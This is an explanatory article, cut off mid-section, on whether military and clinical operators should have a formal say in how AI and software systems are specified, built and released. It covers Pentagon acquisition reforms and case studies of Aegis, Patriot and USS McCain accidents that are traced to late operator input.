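# Giving operators a formal say in how AI systems are specified, built and released

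## Operators, developers and the decisions at issue

Operator participation in AI development is the practice of giving the people who use an AI system in the field a say in how others specify, build and release it. Here, operators are soldiers, clinicians, power-grid control room engineers and others whose work can kill someone if the system makes a mistake. They seldom choose the system. A company or government team builds it, an employer orders or buys it, and the operators receive it last, often with a training course and a support number. The question is whether they should have a formal say in the earlier decisions and, if so, how strong that say should be. Much of the written record on this question comes from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025), because it has long had to document who may make which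 decisions when it buys equipment.

### Four parties and one complaint

The operator works for a deploying organisation, such as an army or a hospital, which uses the system and is responsible for the results. The developer builds the system or trains the model inside it. In defence, a government programme office usually acts as an intermediary between them, buying the system and managing the contract. Hospitals rarely have such an office, and a purchasing or IT department does part of the same job.

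Suppose an army buys an AI tool for the staff of a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers. The tool takes in drone video, radar tracks and written reports and produces a ranked list of suggested targets, each with a confidence score. A targeting officer works through the list, and the commander decides what to strike. After some weeks, the officer notices that a vehicle last seen fifty minutes ago can rank as high as one seen a minute ago. The screen doesn't show how old a sighting is. After fifty minutes, the vehicle may have driven off, and someone else may be parked there.

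An operator with a complaint tells her superior, who may pass it to the army office in charge of that kind of equipment. That office weighs it against what other units want and asks the programme office for a change. The programme office checks whether the contract covers the work, finds the money and writes to the company. A product manager there adds the request to a list, and if it ranks high enough, a programmer eventually sees it.

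The complaint can be lost at any of these stages. The officer may be too busy to report the problem and instead routinely ask for sighting times by radio. Her superior may blame poor training. The army office may find that the written requirement does not mention the age of sightings and conclude that the tool works as ordered. The programme office may agree with the complaint but have no money until next year. Or the complaint may reach the programmer only as "add timestamps", so he adds them and leaves the ranking unchanged. This last failure is probably the hardest to catch, since everyone involved can honestly record the complaint as closed.

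### The decisions, and how much say

The officer might want a say in four decisions: the requirement, development plans, release and fielding. The requirement is the written statement of what the system must do, which the developer builds to and the testers test against. It should have included the age of sightings. Development plans set out what the developer works on next and what waits. Release is the developer's decision to make a version available to users, and fielding is the deploying organisation's decision to put that version into operational use. An army can decline to field a version the company has released, or keep using an old version long after the company has turned to newer ones.

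A formal channel is a written arrangement that specifies who speaks for the operators, which of these decisions they speak on, and what the recipient must do with their input. Channels differ most in what they require of the recipient.

| Level of authority | What the recipient owes the operators | Example from the invented brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word of the decision before it takes effect | The company tells the staff that next week's version will rank targets differently. |
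| Consultation | A request for their views before deciding | The programme office asks targeting officers which of two displays to build first. |
| Duty to answer | A written reply, with reasons | Within thirty days the programme office must explain why it will or will not change the ranking. |
| Approval | No action without their consent | The tool goes to a second brigade only after the officers' representative signs. |

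A single channel can give operators different levels of say over different decisions, such as approval over fielding but only notice of a release. A higher level does not always mean more influence. An officer who must sign for a finished tool the day before an exercise can formally withhold approval but in practice can hardly refuse. An officer whom the designers merely consult may change the whole product if the consultation comes in the first month.

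### Waterfall and iterative development

How early operators can give useful input depends on how the developer works. In waterfall development, the stages follow a fixed order: someone writes the requirements, engineers design to them, programmers code the design, and testers check the result against the requirements. Users see a working product only near the end, when adding a forgotten requirement means reopening every earlier stage. In iterative development, the team works in short cycles. In each cycle it builds a small working version, users try it, and the team uses what they find to plan the next one. The early cycles aim at a "minimum viable product", the smallest version that users would find worth having.

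The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has pressed the Pentagon for years to move from linear to iterative development. *Defense Acquisition Reform*, Oakley's testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2025, compares the two. In linear development, managers fix the requirements at the outset and measure progress against a baseline of cost, schedule and performance. In iterative development, the requirements change as it becomes clear what the product can do, and managers repeatedly ask whether the outcome is worth more money. Leading companies, she reported, collect feedback from the product's operators throughout. But GAO picked those companies from rankings, awards and records of financial success, so the sample contains no firms that iterated and failed. It is decent evidence of how successful firms work, but weaker evidence that iteration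 made them successful.

The consequences of getting it wrong are better documented. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the US Army has tried three times since 2018 to develop an augmented-reality headset for close combat, in a programme estimated to cost $1.8 billion. It produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which fell short of what soldiers needed. The Army may use some of them for testing, and the rest are going into storage.

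Short development cycles do not by themselves give operators a say, because a company can rebuild its product every two weeks and test each version only on its own staff.

### How the Pentagon buys

A Pentagon purchase begins with a sponsor, the military organisation that states the need and officially represents the future users. Its staff may have last done the users' job years ago. The programme manager, who heads the programme office, turns the need into a contract and is responsible for cost and schedule. Developmental testers check whether the product meets its specification, while operational testers check whether it works for ordinary users in realistic conditions. The brigade's tool could pass developmental testing and fail operational testing, because nobody specified the age of sightings.

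The rules depend on the acquisition pathway. The Department of Defense instruction *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) governs the choice among six pathways, four of which Oakley counts as directly related to weapons. The urgent pathway is for needs that the Pentagon must meet in less than two years. The middle tier covers rapid prototypes and systems that can reach the field within five years. Major capability acquisition handles large, complex programmes, such as aircraft and ships. The software acquisition pathway is for buying software in short cycles, and it requires a user agreement, which commits the sponsor and the programme manager to continuous user involvement. The other two cover services and business systems.

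Choosing a faster pathway has made less difference than one might expect. Oakley found programmes on the middle tier that planned five years of prototyping followed by five or more of development. Major programmes took almost 12 years on average to go from programme start to a first usable capability, and a year later GAO put the average at more than 12. GAO partly blames policies that treat iterative development as mainly for software. An AI tool is software, but the radar or drone that supplies its data may be developed much more slowly, and what the targeting officer can see depends on both.

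### What the 2025 reforms changed

Until 2025, a military service that wanted a new system submitted its requirement through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). According to Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025), the services wrote lengthy justifications, which then went through layers of approval at the Joint Staff, the headquarters staff that serves the most senior US officers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had ended the system in a memo of 20 August. The public text with the memo's title, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated 7 November, and the department's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*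 lists it with that day's acquisition directives.

Under the November text, each service decides its own requirements. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which used to validate them, must stop doing so as far as the law allows and must rank the armed forces' main operational problems once a year. A document now counts as a joint requirement only if the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs signs a memorandum giving the legal basis. The Joint Staff then has 15 days to settle it, with a single round of comments. The Joint Staff also still receives needs from the combatant commands, which run operations.

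If the targeting officer were in the US Army, the Army could now add the age of sightings to the requirement without persuading anyone outside the Army, though she might not have a say in the decision. The memo orders each service to review its own requirements process. The aims of these reviews include earlier contact with industry, more freedom for acquisition staff to trade performance for speed, and fewer approvals. The memo refers to troops as the people who receive the capability. Hegseth and Feinberg also ruled out new review layers that might slow fielding as officials carry out the changes. A service that wanted to give operators a right of approval would have to explain why that was not such a layer. Consulting operators during a development cycle would be easier to defend. Speaking to Breaking Defense about the August memo, one service official welcomed the speed but asked whether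 it was "in the right direction."

The acquisition memo of 7 November put purchasing on what Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) quotes as a "wartime footing". Its main change is a new official, the portfolio acquisition executive, who runs a group of related programmes. Programme managers report directly to this executive, whom the directive calls "the single accountable official" for results, and all major acquisition activities are to move under such executives within two years, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth looking to sideline laggards in acquisition community, industry* (2025). The Air Force named its first five in January 2026. All five already ran programmes under the old title of programme executive officer, according to Military Times' *Air Force outlines acquisition changes supporting Hegseth mandate* (2026), but they gained the power to decide how to balance a system's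 cost, schedule and performance.

The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published with the memos, sets out where operators come into that balancing. Programme managers and portfolio executives may trade away parts of a requirement within set thresholds. If a trade goes past a threshold, or the executive thinks a wider discussion would help, the executive "can engage" the operational community through a body called a Capability Trade Council. In the terms of the table above, this is consultation at the executive's discretion. Suppose showing the age of sightings would delay the brigade's tool by four months. If dropping that feature fell within the thresholds, the programme manager could drop it and the officer might never hear why.

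The same executive gains other powers relevant to her complaint. Under the strategy, the executive will directly supervise professionals in several disciplines, including testing, and the services will regain oversight of testing for most programmes. *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Army gave its portfolio executives the decision on "materiel release" in July 2026. Materiel release is the Army's own judgement that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable enough to go to the troops, so despite its name it belongs with fielding rather than with a developer's release.

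An operator with a complaint therefore has fewer offices to go through, and one person has the authority to approve the request. But that person works under a memo that makes speed of delivery "our organizing principle" (quoted in Hastings, 2026), and planned personnel rules would allow immediate removal for poor performance or chronic delay. A defect that operators report late will look to that person much like a delay. How that person responds may depend heavily on whether "poor performance" comes to include delivering tools that soldiers cannot use.

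Congress has moved somewhat in the other direction. GAO notes that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 wrote portfolio executives into law and required them to use iterative development cycles, which at least give users regular chances to give their views. The rules for software also look unchanged so far. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists the replacement of JCIDS in January 2026 and a change to the general pathway instruction in April, but its latest entry for the software pathway is the instruction of October 2020. GAO said in June 2026 that it was too soon to see results.

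### One customer or very many

All these procedures assume that the government orders a system and a developer builds it to order. This is true of the brigade's tool, for which the army writes the requirement, pays for the work, tests the product and can refuse to accept it. The army's operators are the main users the developer has to please, even if their complaints don't reach the developer reliably.

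The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, decides what to train and when to release it, without a requirement written by a sponsor. It sells the same model to law firms, schools, programmers and armies. The targeting officer is one of very many users, and her army is one of thousands of customers. The army can decline to buy the model, refuse to field a version, or bargain over terms of use. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have ended up in court over such terms. But the army has no contractual say in what the developer trains next unless it negotiates one.

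A fair argument for leaving it that way is that a change that makes a model bolder in suggesting targets could make it worse at advising a nurse, and the brigade's staff have no special standing to decide for the nurse. But the brigade's mistakes kill people who never agreed to any terms of use, and a developer that hears only from its largest group of customers may never learn of those mistakes. Both points are reasons not to give one group of operators a veto over release, but neither is much of a reason not to tell operators what has changed or answer them when they report a danger.

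The Pentagon is moving towards products of this second sort. Hegseth has said that commercial products will be the default, and *US Army to Prioritize CSOs, OTAs In Software Acquisition* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, issued a memo in August 2026 giving priority to commercial software. In practice, a product of one sort often contains a product of the other. The company that makes the brigade's tool might write the map display and the ranking rules itself and license a frontier model to read the incoming reports. If the ranking rules ignore the age of a sighting, the programme office can order a fix under its contract. If the model misreads the time in a scout's message, the company can filter the model's output or switch to another supplier, but the people able to retrain the model work for its supplier and may not know about the brigade.

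## What happens when operators are heard too late

The main safety argument for involving operators early comes from studying accidents. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces several military disasters beyond the crews' fatal mistakes to choices that contractors and procurement officials had made years earlier with little advice from future users. He calls this explanation software development lifecycle theory. The accidents he studies mostly involve software built through waterfall development, where operators give their input late.

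In his account, late input leads to accidents in three ways. The first is a confusing interface. Software can meet every written requirement and still hide the figure an operator needs, or make a dangerous setting easy to change by accident. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, told Ding that an insect could have landed on one early Patriot missile interface and changed the settings. The Army had already paid for the interface and fielded it anyway. The second is an undiscovered hazard, because developers who don't know how a unit works in the field can't test for what the software will do there. The third is a known hazard that has become too expensive to fix. Operators or testers report it, but by then a repair would mean reopening the design, so the system ships with the fault.

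Ding adds that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that bear on safety are made at the concept stage. That figure goes back to Frola and Miller's 1984 work on aircraft, so it is a rough guide to software at best.

### Two older explanations

Most writing on military accidents draws on one of two theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them, normal accidents theory, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Such systems need central control because they are tightly coupled, and local judgement because they are complex. Perrow concluded that accidents in them are inevitable because no organisation can fully provide both.

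High reliability organisations theory began with studies of places that had surprisingly few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. The researchers credited the people and their habits, which included paying constant attention to small failures, deferring to experience, and letting front-line workers set aside a foolish rule in a crisis.

| | Late operator input | Normal accidents | High reliability |
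|---|---|---|---|
| Whose choices matter most | Contractors and procurement officials | The military organisation using the system | The military organisation using the system |
| When they matter | At the contract and requirements stage, often a decade or more before | In design and in operation | After fielding, in training and daily practice |
| What sets off the accident | A predictable problem that nobody fixed | An interaction that nobody expected | A mistake that ill-prepared operators fail to contain |

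Both older theories also have weaknesses. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow rated whole industries for complexity and coupling, and that some of those he rated most dangerous, such as aircraft, have very low accident rates. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred the ratings partly from the accident records. The high reliability researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a crew can delay or divert an aircraft. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers built slack into it, with separate sectors and wide gaps between planes. This last point supports Ding, because it means that designers created some of the safety credited to good crews.

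His own test has two steps. He first looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known fault that came from the development process, did not add complexity, and was one that better training could not fix. He then asks whether development created the conditions the other theories rely on, such as a needlessly complex system or a crew that could not have understood it. The second step somewhat favors his theory, because somebody designed every complex system and a determined reader can always find a design decision behind the complexity.

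### Displays that crews misread

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes, pursuing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and pairs weapons with targets. Aegis correctly tracked the airliner's altitude as it climbed, but the crew reported that the plane was descending, as an attacking fighter might.

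The display showed a plane's altitude but had no indicator for its rate of change. To tell whether a plane was climbing or descending during a fight, an operator had to compare successive readings in his head or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. He had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of the system. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it and lost the argument.

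RCA had little contact with the Navy. The company wrote a requirements document, the Navy read it, and officers came back for one meeting of a few hours. Jaffe said these officers were senior programme staff who had never operated such systems. But he granted that his managers had decent reasons to refuse the indicator. The screen had little room, the crew already had too much to read, and the width of the radar's vertical beam could muddle the calculation. His supervisor finally said that the Navy had never asked for it.

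Another explanation of the mistaken "descending" call fits the theory less well than Ding allows. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed what may have happened to the airliner's track number, the label the radar system gives each target. The Vincennes had labelled the plane 4474. A nearby ship had entered the same plane under another number, and Aegis automatically switched to that number, then reassigned 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 after that would have received the readings of a plane that really was descending.

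If Dotterway is right, Jaffe's indicator would have correctly shown a descent, but for the wrong aircraft. Normal accidents theory explains that error better than a missing display does. Ding replies that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it changed a track number, and that specialists knew of the risk. This is a fair point, but it supports a different feature, which operators might have requested only after realistic trials with several ships. The actual trials were not realistic, since the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reported that the contractor's test site was on land and couldn't fire missiles, and that crews could guess where the test threats would come from. Its auditors had finished their interviews months before the shootdown, so hindsight did not influence the answers.

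High reliability theory accounts for the crew's inexperience with Aegis under stress. One officer reportedly used his screen to hold sticky notes. Better training might have helped, though the crew had only about four minutes from when the plane appeared on the radar to the decision to fire. The Navy's investigators wrote 153 pages that referred to the captain more than 70 times and never mentioned RCA. They looked so little at the design that their silence about it is poor evidence that it was sound.

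On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS McCain turned across the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and the collision killed ten sailors. Northrop Grumman had supplied the destroyer's bridge system, which replaced mechanical throttles with touch-screen controls. In 2019 Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed the minutes before the collision for the news organisation ProPublica.

The captain distrusted the system, which had signalled more than 60 steering faults that month, so he ran it in a backup mode. This mode let one station take over steering without the confirmation from sailors at both stations that the normal mode requires. When the captain split steering and speed between two sailors, steering went to the wrong one, and the only sign was a small box of green text on each screen. The helmsman believed he had lost steering and called it out. Meanwhile, the controls for the two propeller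 shafts were no longer linked, so an order to slow down slowed only the left shaft and the ship swung left. The collision came three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

The Navy had not consulted its own human factors experts on the modernised system. When it surveyed crews after the accident, they overwhelmingly preferred physical throttles. According to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), the admiral in charge of the ship programmes called this "probably the number-one feedback from the fleet". He also said that no particular Navy specification covered bridge design, which left much of it to the shipbuilders. Without a specification, operators had no requirement to correct. The Navy planned to spend seven years fitting throttles and simpler screens to new destroyers and 32 existing ones.

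Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. But NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. This finding fits high reliability theory well. The chief petty officer who trained the sailors had himself received at most an hour of instruction, and the bridge crew were badly tired. The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review* reported that a Navy review of the 2017 collisions named a mismatch between operational needs and available resources as the principal cause.

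The same theory explains the captain's workaround less well. It holds that experienced people are right to bypass procedures that don't work, but here an experienced officer bypassed a troublesome mode and lost a safeguard. He had little chance of knowing that, since the manual on board was three years out of date. Normal accidents theory is the least useful. The crowded strait and needlessly complex controls fit it, but several of the faults were already known. In 2014 the Navy learned that one component failed when it tracked more than 150 ships, and told sailors to delete some.

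The McCain is the strongest case for the interface route. Better training might have helped the crew notice the green text, but with two physical throttles they could have seen that one was set lower than the other. Miller and colleagues also found that Northrop Grumman kept improving the system between installations, so a sailor who changed ships might find different controls. Frequent revision can confuse operators even when each version is better than the last.

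### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have engaged the missile never fired because of a timing problem that the Army had warned Patriot crews about four days earlier.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the mechanism. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. Before using the count, the computer had to convert it to a number with a fractional part, which its 24-bit registers could hold only approximately, and the loss of precision grew with the count.

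After the Patriot had run for one hour, its time was wrong by 0.0034 seconds and its range gate had shifted by about 7 metres. After eight hours the shift was 55 metres, or 20 per cent. After about 20 hours it was 137 metres, or 50 per cent, and the Patriot could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, which had shifted its range gate by 687 metres.

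Engineers had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and defend against Soviet aircraft, running for only a few hours in each place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place. The Army's Patriot office received Israeli data on the drift on 11 February. Officials assumed that other units did not run their systems for eight hours at a time, but they corrected the software and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned units about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), drawing on Army documents, reported that the software had been in Saudi Arabia since 24 February.

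Ding blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors, and writes that specialists did not give the upgrade priority. The disconnect is clear, but the lack of priority is harder to see, because five days from data to release is quick, the Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and officials attributed the last delay to wartime transport. The crew could have managed without the new software by turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. They needed somebody to tell them to do this before 20 hours had passed, but GAO found that officials had never used the Israeli data to work out that limit.

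The clock's drift was an undiscovered hazard for most of its life, but for the last two weeks it was known and easy to avoid. Earlier consultation would probably not have exposed it. If the designers had asked a soldier in the 1970s, he would have described short stops in Germany, and they would have built much the same clock. The useful knowledge came from crews in the field in 1991. Israeli commanders attached data recorders and found the drift, while American commanders had declined to attach them for fear that they might shut the system down.

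Normal accidents theory explains little here, since engineers understood the cause and had a fix. Ding also rules out the high reliability account, arguing that a better Army culture could not have prevented the failure. That seems too strong, because an organisation that worried constantly about small failures would have wanted those recordings and asked its batteries how long they had been running.

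### Faults that operators had already reported

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. On 23 March, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile but hurt nobody. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Ding counts all three among the system's 12 engagements in the war, although the Patriot was the one hit in the second.

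The Patriot missile system was bad at telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and its users knew it. The weakness had shown up in training exercises, and pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. Operational testers had found that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, but nobody had corrected this or taught crews about it. In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the identification fault had never led to a robust fix.

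Ding traces the Patriot system's problems to the modernisation contract that Raytheon won in 1985. The company followed the waterfall model, and nobody tested whether soldiers could manage the automatic modes until the basic design was fixed. An Army research project on the vigilance of Patriot crews grew to cover 20 years of the system's history. The researchers warned against putting too much blame on the crews and blamed faulty early concepts that had proved "difficult and expensive to correct".

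This is the clearest example of a known hazard that went unrepaired because of the cost. The delay was only part of the problem. Pilots, crews and testers had all described the danger before the war, but the officials who could have paid for a repair did not have to make one or explain why not. An earlier meeting with operators would not have solved this, but a duty to answer them might have, because somebody would have had to sign a letter saying that the Army would go to war with the fault in place.

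The rival theories each explain part of what happened. Patriot radars placed close together could generate false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. This probably contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, and Ding accepts it as the sort of unexpected interaction that Perrow described, but it played no part in the other two incidents. High reliability theory accounts for inexperienced crews who trusted the automation too much. But the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little good information to justify overruling the computer.

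### The Kabul airlift

Ding's remaining case is a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. It scheduled arrivals and departures with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software organisation, which develops in short cycles with constant user feedback. Kessel Run had replaced a project awarded to Lockheed Martin in 2006, whose developers had still had little contact with users ten years after officials set its requirements.

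During the evacuation, the tool began failing to load because there were more flights than it could handle. Within 12 hours, the team had added computing capacity and compressed the display to show more missions at once. Liaison officers passed on what planners in the air operations centre needed, and engineers tested each change in a separate copy of the system before releasing it.

Neither rival theory predicts this very well, because the operation was improvised, hurried and more complex than anyone had planned for. But the tool did break, and short cycles and close contact with users had not revealed its limit beforehand. The case is therefore evidence that these practices help teams repair software quickly, but hardly any evidence that they reveal problems early. Part of the repair was more computing power, which an attentive contractor could have supplied under any development model.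 Much of the testimony comes from Kessel Run's own staff and Air Force officials. Ding himself cautions that this was one mission and that the consequences of failure were milder. A scheduling error might have sent a plane off without a tanker to refuel it, or forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers.

### How much weight the cases can bear

Ding's cases are hard tests in one respect, because writers in the rival traditions often use the Vincennes, the Patriot and the McCain as their own examples. But he chose systems that had killed people, and most military software of the period came out of something like the waterfall process. If hundreds of harmless systems were developed the same way, finding that process behind a few fatal ones is weak evidence of how much it raised the risk. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, from the early 1990s,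 found ill-defined requirements and flawed testing across defence software. These problems usually led to delays, higher costs and poorer performance, and one upgrade was running eight years late.

"Waterfall" is also a loose label. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) describes some versions that go through the stages once and others in which a failure at any stage sends the team back to an earlier one. The theory concerns whether operators can still change the design, and a programme's official model is only a rough guide to that. All the cases come from the United States because Ding could get interviews and archives there. Armed forces that buy software differently would make a useful comparison.

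In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries the Aegis combat system, shot down one American fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The US Navy released its investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly, and that the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The Navy then found the same software problem across the fleet and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

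Ding would expect all this. But the cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, and investigators judged the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed a lack of joint training, of forceful backup on the ship and of cohesion in the group, as a high reliability theorist would. Perrow was interested in coincidences, and there was one here: a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the engagement, while the radar on the early-warning plane overhead was having problems. Because all three theories fit the accident so easily, it provides little support for any of them.

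Researchers could get better evidence by comparing accidents per operating hour across many systems, in programmes that involved users early and in those that didn't, adjusting for how dangerous each system's work was. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or a direct rebuttal of the theory. The main public follow-up is an interview with Ding, War on the Rocks' *Machine Failing* (2025). The data would be hard to assemble. Military accident boards tend to avoid examining the design process, and the Navy's system for tracking equipment problems held no report on the McCain's type of bridge system until the year after the collision. Other fields keep failure databases, and *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) lists examples for medical devices, aviation, railways and chemicals.

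There is also a principled objection to continuous delivery. Ding doubts that it suits nuclear command and control if it means doing without a written specification, and he cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Leveson is much blunter in her Nautilus Institute essay, *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, where she calls it "patently false" that developers of safety-critical systems must build something before they can know what to build. She wants careful analysis of requirements first, and would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether because nobody can adequately assure its safety.

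Her objection applies to skipping the requirements, not to early operator input. Engineers can write a rigorous specification with operators in the room, try it on mock-ups and simulators, and then build in a strict sequence. Ding tends to treat early input and short cycles as one reform, and his cases would better support early input if he separated the two. Jaffe's altitude indicator only required people at a meeting in the 1970s to be receptive, while the Kabul repair required a team that could release new software the same day.

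### From older software to machine learning

None of the five cases involves machine learning, in which developers train a model on data instead of writing the rules themselves. Ding argues that military AI will still be software, bought by many of the same offices, and that the old problems will recur. This is reasonable, but his three routes don't apply equally well to machine learning.

The interface route should carry over to AI almost unchanged, because it depends on a person reading a display under pressure and hardly at all on how the software reached its answer. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, makes the comparison with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. An operator had to confirm the machine's actions, which was supposed to guarantee safety, but it still gave six patients overdoses,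 three of them fatal, while the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible. In the invented brigade from the previous section, a targeting officer who approves a ranked list without seeing the age of each sighting is in much the same position, and still would be if the ranking came from machine learning.

Undiscovered hazards are likely to be more common in trained models. The fault at Dhahran was in the code, and GAO could check the correction by redoing the arithmetic, but a trained model has no comparable line of code to inspect. Its behaviour depends on how closely conditions in the field resemble its training data, and operators are often the first to notice when the two differ. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) therefore treats machine learning as closer to a continuing service than a finished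 product, with frequent communication during design and feedback throughout use. Methods for turning that feedback into requirements are less developed. According to *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), industry guidelines tell developers to link errors to what users need, but requirements engineering for AI does not yet incorporate this advice.

Operators will miss some of these hazards, however early anyone asks them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients and used past healthcare spending to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this error. A doctor who saw one patient at a time would probably have missed it too, because it was a pattern across thousands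 of people that took statistics to find.

AI differs most from earlier systems when a hazard is known but expensive to fix. Fixing the Patriot was expensive because it meant reopening a design that engineers had settled years before. A developer can often adjust an AI model after release, by retraining it or filtering its output, so a late complaint may still lead to a fix. But retraining to correct one behaviour can disturb others, so the whole model has to be tested again. Some choices also remain expensive to reverse, such as which sensors to fit or what data to record. For example, retraining can't recover the time of each sighting if nobody stored it.

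Nothing about machine learning makes institutional neglect less likely. Kroll and colleagues argue that before many famous disasters, people knew of the dangers but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. The Patriot's users had described its identification fault for years before 2003. A company that can retrain its model in a week may still leave a reported fault unfixed for years if no one there has to reply to the report.

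## Choosing who speaks for the operators

A duty to answer operators does little unless someone has the right to take complaints to the person who must answer them. In the invented brigade, several dozen people of different ranks and on different shifts may use the targeting tool, and they won't all want the same changes. The developer can't meet all of them every week, so a person or a group has to speak for the rest. Armed forces mostly use one of five arrangements, or a mixture. One of these, the product owner, is named after the person in iterative development who decides what the team builds next.

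| Representative | In the brigade's case | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements officer | A staff officer at army headquarters who writes and defends the requirement | Knows the budget and the other units' needs | May never have used the tool, and soon moves on |
| Serving operator as product owner | A targeting officer who sets the developer's priorities | Knows the work as it is now and can decide quickly | Her habits may shape the product, and her unit loses her |
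| Standing user panel | Officers from several brigades who meet every few months | Covers different kinds of user | Members have other jobs and little time to prepare |
| Experimental unit | A unit that tries out new equipment full time | Has time to try things properly | Its members stop being ordinary users |
| Technical staff posted to units | A programmer who works beside the targeting officers | Sees problems that nobody would think to report | Can rarely change the contractor's product |

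### The requirements officer and the Naval Postgraduate School study

The Pentagon usually chooses a requirements officer to speak for operators. In *Disconnected From the Front Lines*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School (the US Navy's graduate university), naval officers Kunz, Pawlak and Westfall (2022) examined how well this works. They asked whether the people running programmes lacked operational knowledge and whether programmes suffered for it. They compared the career rules for acquisition officers in each service and reviewed existing studies of five aircraft, but did not survey anyone. The aircraft were the F-22, F-35 and F/A-18E/F Super Hornet fighters, the F-111 fighter-bomber and the B-2 stealth bomber.

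They found that operators take part most while the sponsor is drafting the requirement, then are largely absent until testing, which may be years later. In between, the programme office turns broad requirements into detailed specifications and decides what to give up when money or weight allowance runs short. Its main contact with users during this period is the requirements officer, typically a commander or lieutenant colonel who has just finished commanding a unit and has no acquisition training. The officer usually works in a different place from the programme office and spends much of the day on budgets and current problems in the fleet. The posting lasts 18 to 24 months on average, which is about how long it takes to start doing the job well. Many officers leave early for a bigger command or retirement, leaving the post empty.

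Both programmes that the thesis counts as successes had people with operational experience working inside them. The Navy staffed the Super Hornet's office with former fighter aviators retrained in acquisition. When the two-seat version fell 33 nautical miles short of the range requirement, the Navy ruled that the single-seat version met it and left the design alone. Government auditors disagreed, but the shortfall never became a serious problem in service. Development came in slightly under cost and only slightly late.

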